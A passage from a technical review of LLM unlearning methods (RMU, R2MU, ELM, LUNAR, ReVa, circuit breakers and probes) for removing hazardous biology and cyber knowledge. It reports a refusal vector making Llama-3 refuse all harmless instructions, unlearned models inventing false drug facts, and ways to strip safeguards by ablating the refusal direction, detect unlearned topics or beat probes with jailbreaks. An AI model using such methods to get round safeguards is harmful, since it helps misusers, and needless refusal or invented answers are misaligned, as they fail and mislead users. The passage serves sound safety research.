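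On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, the smaller model was unaffected, but the larger one fell from 93.8% to 72.9%. None of these problems involves biology or hacking, so forget words can't explain the drop. The likely cause is the retain set. Its Wikipedia articles don't resemble a model's step-by-step reasoning, and nothing in RMU's training protects activations on text unlike the retain set.

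#### R2MU

To deal with both problems, Wang and colleagues developed Reasoning-aware Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (R2MU). It adds two terms to RMU's loss:

L = L_RMU + α · L_unthink + β · L_CoT

L_unthink uses chains of thought that the model produces about segments of each forget text. It pushes the activations on these chains of thought toward c·u, as RMU does with the forget texts themselves. L_CoT is a second retain loss that keeps activations close to their original values on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The weights α and β here are separate from RMU's own retain weight.

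The reasoning score in this table is the average of MATH-500, AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond (hard science questions):

| Model and method | Leaking chains of thought | WMDP answers | Reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 72.5 | 61.8 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| 8B, RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| 8B, R2MU without L_CoT | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| 8B, R2MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 46.4 |
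| 14B, original | 86.5 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| 14B, RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
| 14B, R2MU without L_CoT | 0.8 | 31.0 | 16.9 | 68.2 |
| 14B, R2MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 63.0 | 68.4 |

In the version without L_CoT, the smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning tests, including GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%. It had evidently stopped producing usable answers. Checking MMLU alone would have missed this failure, since the model scored almost the same there as with plain RMU, presumably because that test leaves no room for reasoning.

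The backdoor account may explain the collapse. If every chain of thought in the training data is one to be disrupted, the model can learn to treat thinking itself as the trigger. The marker that opens a chain of thought would then set off the disruption even on a harmless question, as "SARS-CoV-2" does in an anatomy question. Adding mathematical chains of thought to the retain data breaks that association, and the reasoning scores recover.

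The model mainly recovers the abilities that the retain data covers. R2MU almost fully restores reasoning, but MMLU scores in both models stay 5 to 7 points below the original, about the same as with plain RMU.

#### Retained facts that resemble the forgotten ones

In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) tested R2MU on a harder task, a version of TOFU with chains of thought. They used R2MU to make an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU's invented authors. The model's final answers leaked nothing, but 95% to 100% of its replies to questions about forgotten authors collapsed into fragments and loops. In the paper's example, the model never finishes its reasoning, so it gives no answer.

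The damage extended beyond the forgotten authors. The model's combined score on questions about retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585. The more authors the model had to forget, the lower the score. It combines four measures, and one bad measure can pull the whole score down, so we can't tell from it whether the harmless answers were wrong, garbled or both.

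These results don't really contradict those of Wang and colleagues. Mathematics was in R2MU's retain data and looks nothing like hazardous biology, whereas a retained author's biography looks almost exactly like a forgotten author's. Maccoby and Wang are also presenting a rival method and may not have tuned R2MU as carefully as its inventors did.

R2MU can also fail by removing too little. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* adapted it to two models that accept images. It did little harm to the facts the models should have kept, but accuracy on the facts it was supposed to remove stayed above 45%. One of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, had scored only about 52% on those facts before unlearning.

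## Is nonsense a fault, and what could the model say instead?

Nonsense is a poor reply to almost everyone except someone building a weapon, for whom it is a good one. Developers can instead train the model to write fluent text, steer it toward admitting it can't answer, or have separate software stop the model and show a message. But the fluent text is often false, and refusals are easier to get around than nonsense.

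### Why a developer might accept it

A garbled reply gives a misuser no information, and readers can usually tell that something has gone wrong. Someone might act on a fluent wrong answer about a drug, but not on the word "The" followed by blank lines.

Unlearning that produces nonsense also takes less work and computing time. RMU's forget set is plain text, so nobody has to write questions or approved refusals. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared RMU with IDK-AP, which trains a model to say that it doesn't know. For IDK-AP, they first had to use a reasoning model to turn the biology forget texts into questions and answers. Training then took 211 minutes on two GPUs, compared with 4 minutes for RMU.

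Some developers aim for uninformative output on purpose. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train a model to spread its probability over many possible next tokens. They measure the spread by entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is highest, at log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely:

forget loss per token = max(0, τ · log V − H(p))

The setting τ, between 0 and 1, determines how unsure the model must be about the next token before the loss reaches zero. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and τ = 0.5, this happens when the model is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 179 tokens. Training then stops pushing on that prediction, which limits damage elsewhere.

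The broken state is also detectable inside the model, because the activations change sharply when a circuit breaker acts. Zou and colleagues suggest that a probe could detect this change and stop the reply, and the system could then tell the user that the request was flagged as harmful. The user would see little or none of the nonsense. The researchers did not test this proposal, though they did test a similar probe on models without circuit breakers.

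### What nonsense costs

A student who asks about bacteria and gets incoherent fragments can't tell whether the service is broken, the topic is off limits or the question was badly phrased. If the model refused instead, the student would at least know that the topic was off limits.

The reply isn't always obvious nonsense, either. Gu and colleagues asked an RMU model about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks. The model made up a description of the drug. This weakens the argument that RMU's failures are harmless because everyone can recognize them.

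RMU models rarely answer "I don't know." When Gu and colleagues asked WMDP's biology questions without answer options, the RMU model refused or expressed uncertainty 1.4% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the original model. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice version, the RMU model chose it 8.8% of the time, less than the 20% expected from random guessing.

AI agents raise a different problem, because other software acts on what they write. If a circuit breaker takes effect in the middle of a function call, the result may be a malformed command, which the software will probably reject. But it may also be a valid command with the wrong file name or recipient. Zou and colleagues' agent tests measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, so they don't show how often it writes valid commands with wrong details.

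Standard scores give researchers little reason to fix any of this. The language model that judges BLADE's replies rates their quality only on retained questions, so garbled answers on the forget set don't lower the score. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* notes that its own forgetting score doesn't penalize garbled replies either, because any reply that doesn't reproduce the forgotten answer scores well. None of the versions tested in that paper refused any of the 400 forget-set questions. But one setting gave more coherent replies than the base method and also resisted relearning best, so robust unlearning doesn't necessarily require gibberish.

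### Can outsiders tell that a model has been unlearned?

Nonsense on one subject is a strong hint that a developer removed something. An attacker who notices it knows where to look.

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that such hints also appear in replies unrelated to the removed subject. They trained small classifiers to tell an original model from a version unlearned with RMU or NPO, using either the text of the replies or the activations just before the model computes its logits. Even on unrelated prompts, accuracy could exceed 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

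For RMU, the accuracy depends heavily on the model and on what the classifier can see. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a page of benchmark results, lists these accuracies on general-knowledge questions, which match the text-based results:

| Model | RMU detected from the text of replies |
|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7% |

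Zephyr's text is almost no help in detecting RMU. Detection from activations was generally more than 90% accurate for all four models, according to Papernotes' research summary *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*. NPO was easier to detect than RMU, and the NPO version of Zephyr could be identified from its text alone 99–100% of the time.

The training data for the classifier also matters. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on replies to a mixture of WMDP and MMLU questions. A classifier trained only on replies to WMDP questions did well on those, but for Llama-3.1-8B its accuracy fell to 52% on MMLU questions. It had presumably learned to recognize gibberish, which doesn't appear in replies to ordinary questions.

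To train such a classifier, an attacker would need replies from both the original and unlearned versions of a model, and a company that serves only the unlearned version doesn't provide the original's replies. But classifiers trained on one model often worked on another, though those trained on Llama-3.1-8B transferred poorly. Attackers with more access may learn what a developer removed, as well as whether anything is missing. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that an attacker who can't retrieve a fact may still be able to infer that it was an unlearning target.

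The fact that nonsense reveals unlearning is a fairly weak argument against it, because the fluent replies to unrelated questions also contained traces of unlearning, and replacing the gibberish wouldn't remove them. A refusal also reveals that a subject is off limits. Only a plausible false answer could hide the removal, and it would mislead the user.

### Training fluent text in place of the removed content

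Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) gives the model something to write instead. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use the original model itself to work out how a novice would continue a dangerous text. For each text in the forget set, they:

1. compute the original model's next-token probabilities with no introduction, P(x);
2. compute them again after an introduction presenting the text as the work of an expert in the subject, and once more after one presenting it as the work of a novice;
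3. raise the probability of tokens that suit the novice and lower that of tokens that suit the expert;
4. train adapters in the model's early layers to match the new probabilities.

The target is:

P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

The exponent η sets the strength of the change, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose η = 1 and only three tokens are possible:

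| Next token | Original | Expert | Novice | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a mutation | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| "unknown" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The probability of the informative token drops from 60% to 4%, and ordinary words take its place. A retain loss keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original ones.

For smaller models, ELM also needs a fluency loss. The steps above train the model on human-written documents, but in use it has to continue text it wrote itself. So Gandikota and colleagues generate continuations from the target probabilities and train the model on those too.

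They measure fluency by reverse perplexity, which is the perplexity of the model's replies according to a different language model. Lower values mean more predictable text:

| Model and method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
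| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 4.8 |

On Zephyr, ELM forgets about as much as RMU and writes much more natural text. On Llama-3, RMU has the better fluency score but leaves much more of the biology knowledge in place. That score, reverse perplexity, is also an imperfect measure, because a model that keeps repeating one word is very predictable and can score well.

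Without the fluency loss, Zephyr's replies were gibberish, and reverse perplexity rose to 29.8, worse than with RMU. So even a target for the next token doesn't guarantee readable text. The fluency loss made little difference on Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B, and Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models distinguish the novice's text from the expert's more precisely.

ELM brings back the novice idea from CUT. A random direction worked just as well in CUT, but not in ELM. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced ELM's novice-based target with a random one, Zephyr's biology accuracy fell only to 57.9%.

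Both ELM and RMU disturb activation norms in Zephyr's early layers on forget text. The norms return to their usual size in the middle layers after ELM but stay disturbed after RMU. This fits the evidence that RMU's large added vector causes the nonsense.

ELM's replies are readable but don't make much sense. When asked how a difference between two virus families affects vaccine development, the model wrote "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and then added that the subject sounded too dangerous to pursue. When an automated attack accompanied a request about bioweapons, the model described a Japanese band. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text sometimes lacks coherent meaning. A user would probably recognize the reply about the band as a failure, but the claim about alphaviruses could pass for an answer.

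### Moving activations toward "I can't answer"

Instead of changing the target text, LUNAR uses a reply that the model can already give. Many models apologize when someone asks about an imaginary country or makes a harmful request. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, move activations on forget texts toward the ones that lead to such replies:

1. Collect reference prompts that the model already declines to answer.
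2. Compute the average output of one MLP on these prompts and on the forget set.
3. Subtract the forget average from the reference average to get a vector r.
4. Train that MLP's output weights so that its output on each forget token becomes the original output plus r, while its outputs on retain text stay the same.

*TULIP* (2026) describes the same method with an adjustable multiplier c on r.

For example, suppose the outputs for two forget tokens are (5, 1) and (3, 3), with an average of (4, 2), and the reference average is (1, 6). Then r = (−3, 4), and the new targets are (2, 5) and (0, 7). Their average equals the reference average, but the difference between the two tokens is still (2, −2). RMU would push both tokens toward the same point.

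That remaining difference helps the model write a relevant refusal. Shen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to forget details of invented business contracts. When asked about one contract, the model wrote "I cannot determine the effective date of the contract" and correctly named both companies. But training that preserves the differences between questions may also preserve much of what the model needs to answer them.

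Shen and colleagues choose the layer by trying several and comparing the resulting replies with model refusals. They prefer replies in which the model says it can't answer, and avoid those in which it gives an irrelevant reason, such as calling a question about a contract dangerous.

They measure forgetting and retention together, using ROUGE-1, which scores how many words a reply shares with the correct answer:

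deviation = 100 × √(ROUGE_forget² + (1 − ROUGE_retain)²)

Zero is perfect. A model that scores 0.05 on forget questions and 0.94 on retain questions has a deviation of 7.8. Refusal quality is the cosine similarity between vectors representing the reply and a set of good refusals, so higher is better. These are the results for Llama-2-7B on the contracts:

| Method | Deviation | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|
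| LUNAR | 7.8 | 0.677 |
| DPO | 22.8 | 0.524 |
| NPO | 39.8 | 0.352 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 0.353 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 34.1 | 0.355 |

DPO trains the model to prefer chosen replies over the original answers. In the example, the model trained with DPO replied vaguely that it wasn't sure what the user was asking, while the models trained with NPO and gradient ascent gave false dates.

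LUNAR's refusal score somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Shen and colleagues choose the layer using nearly the same measure. They also don't compare LUNAR with RMU or test it on WMDP, so we don't know how well it would suppress a whole field such as virology. The results on ordinary facts are encouraging but narrow. When Shen and colleagues removed single facts that Llama-2-7B had learned in its original training, ROUGE-1 was 0 on the forgotten facts and at least 0.98 on the retained ones.

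Attempts to bypass or reverse the change with full access to the weights recovered little, and ROUGE-1 on the contracts stayed below 0.17. But none of these attempts involved fine-tuning, which restored most of the knowledge in RMU models.

LUNAR also depends on the model's existing ability to decline. Shen and colleagues found that models often lose some of this ability when developers fine-tune them on new data, so the method may work much better on some models than on others.

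### Choosing a meaningful target

The simplest change to RMU is to keep its kind of loss and replace the random vector with one that represents a useful concept. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang and colleagues find such a vector by training a linear classifier to separate two kinds of prompt, such as true and false answers. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give the concept vector w. They then train the model toward one of two targets for each forget token, where h is its original activation:

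- Representational addition: h + c · w
- Representational ablation: h − c · (h · w) · w

Addition pushes the activation h toward the concept. With c = 1, ablation removes exactly the part of h that points along the concept direction w. If h = (4, 3) and w = (0, 1), addition with c = 10 gives (4, 13), while ablation with c = 1 gives (4, 0).

The truthfulness experiment shows how much the vector matters. In this table, the TruthfulQA score is accuracy on questions with a single right answer:

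| Zephyr-7B | TruthfulQA | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Add a random vector | 38.4 | 25.6 | 55.9 |
| Add the truthfulness vector | 44.9 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
| Ablate a random vector | 38.6 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| Ablate the truthfulness vector | 26.1 | 32.9 | 52.0 |

Ordinary activations barely point along a random vector, so ablating it removes very little and the model hardly forgets anything. Ablating the truthfulness vector does cause forgetting, but it also makes the model much less truthful and lowers its MMLU score more. When a vector is added instead of ablated, the choice of vector mainly affects what changes besides forgetting.

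Mistral-7B's score on TruthfulQA similarly rose from 28.2% to 34.1% when training added the truthfulness vector. These gains come from the vector's effect on ordinary questions, so they don't mean that the models admit what they have forgotten.

A refusal vector, meant to replace nonsense with a polite reply, can also make a model refuse harmless instructions. When Dang and colleagues added one to Llama-3-8B, refusals of harmless instructions rose from 3.8% to 100%, and on Zephyr they rose from 8.6% to 37.5%. Llama-3's MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the problem. The retain set was Wikipedia articles, which probably did little to preserve normal replies to instructions.

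The reverse is also dangerous, since ablating the refusal vector cut Llama-3's refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%. Choosing the target vector is therefore a safety decision, and someone who controls the unlearning process could use it to remove safeguards. Dang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may only mask the knowledge, so choosing a better target doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

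#### A refusal vector on top of RMU

Gu and colleagues got more useful refusals by starting from a model that RMU had already unlearned. Their method, ReVa, extracts a refusal direction r from this model's activations on 20 prompts it refuses. It then trains the model to move its activations on forget texts toward c·r, using the same kind of loss as RMU. The best results came from aligning the 18th and 25th layers, which are much deeper than RMU's usual layer. The alignment took about 6 minutes.

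They asked each question again after a refusal, to see whether the model would stick to it:

| Method | Refused the first time | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then IDK-AP | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

BLUR is another unlearning method that disrupts activations on forget texts. The models trained with IDK-AP and ReVa refuse about equally often at first, but only 41% of refusals persist after a mild follow-up question with IDK-AP, compared with 75% with ReVa and nearly all with BLUR. Gu and colleagues think training on the words "I don't know" teaches the model to link them to particular phrasings. More than a third of the questions still get no refusal from any of these models.

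### Stopping the reply from outside

Zou and colleagues use the name "harmfulness probe" for the activation classifier that they compared with rerouting. They trained and used it as follows, with the same harmful and harmless data:

1. They ran the data through the original model and recorded the activation of every token in the replies, at layer 16 of Mistral and at the final layer of Llama-3.
2. They trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless activations. One version was linear, and the other was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.
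3. During use, the classifier checked each new token. If it flagged any token as harmful, the system stopped the reply and showed a refusal.

Checking every token makes the probe more likely to catch a harmful reply, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate were 1 in 10,000 tokens and the errors were independent, about 5% of harmless 500-token replies would trigger it. Zou and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that the probe refused about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted model did.

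These are the average attack success rates over five tests:

| Safeguard | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Small neural network probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Rerouting | 3.1% | 11.2% |

On Mistral, the neural network probe did better than rerouting against handwritten jailbreaks (5.2% versus 6.8%) and against altered input vectors (13.0% versus 15.7%).

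The probe's figures are probably too optimistic because the attackers didn't know about it, whereas they could respond directly to the change in the rerouted model. The comparison also left out attacks that supply the start of a reply or alter the activations.

The probe suits a company that serves a model through an interface. The company can update the probe without retraining the model, and users get a clear message. But the probe gives no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can run the model without it. Zou and colleagues note that developers can combine the probe with rerouting, so an attack has to get past both.

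### Fluent falsehoods and fragile refusals

Under the strict definition of unlearning, a confident falsehood may be the correct result, because a model that never saw the data often guesses. When Shen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B again without the contracts, the retrained model gave a precise but false date for one of them.

Gu and colleagues classify invented answers as dishonest and consider them more misleading than admitting uncertainty. They have the better argument for the uses RMU was designed for. A false contract date may do little harm, but a false statement about a pathogen could mislead a doctor or laboratory worker. It might also mislead someone trying to misuse the model, but a developer can't count on that, and honest users would get the same false answers.

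Refusals are the better reply for honest users, but they can hide knowledge the model still has. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained with IDK-AP often answered that it didn't know, but kept high accuracy when they asked in multiple-choice form. Ordinary refusal training has the same weakness, because an attacker only has to get past the refusal.

Teaching a model to refuse consistently is also hard. *REDaCT* reports that PO, a method that trains a model to answer "I don't know", had refusal rates of 74%, 13% and 42% on three sets of invented authors. Models trained with the paper's own method refused every question about the forgotten authors, without inventing facts or producing fragments.

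Developers can combine a refusal with a block. If the model is trained to refuse first, an honest user gets an explanation, and an attacker who defeats the refusal gets nonsense. Zou and colleagues already train Llama-3 roughly this way, by keeping its refusals in the retain set. In the earlier test on a model unlearned with RMU and ILU, removing nearly all the refusals didn't raise WMDP accuracy, so the block still worked. Gibberish is much less of a drawback when most users never see it, though such a model is still vulnerable to anyone who can fine-tune it.
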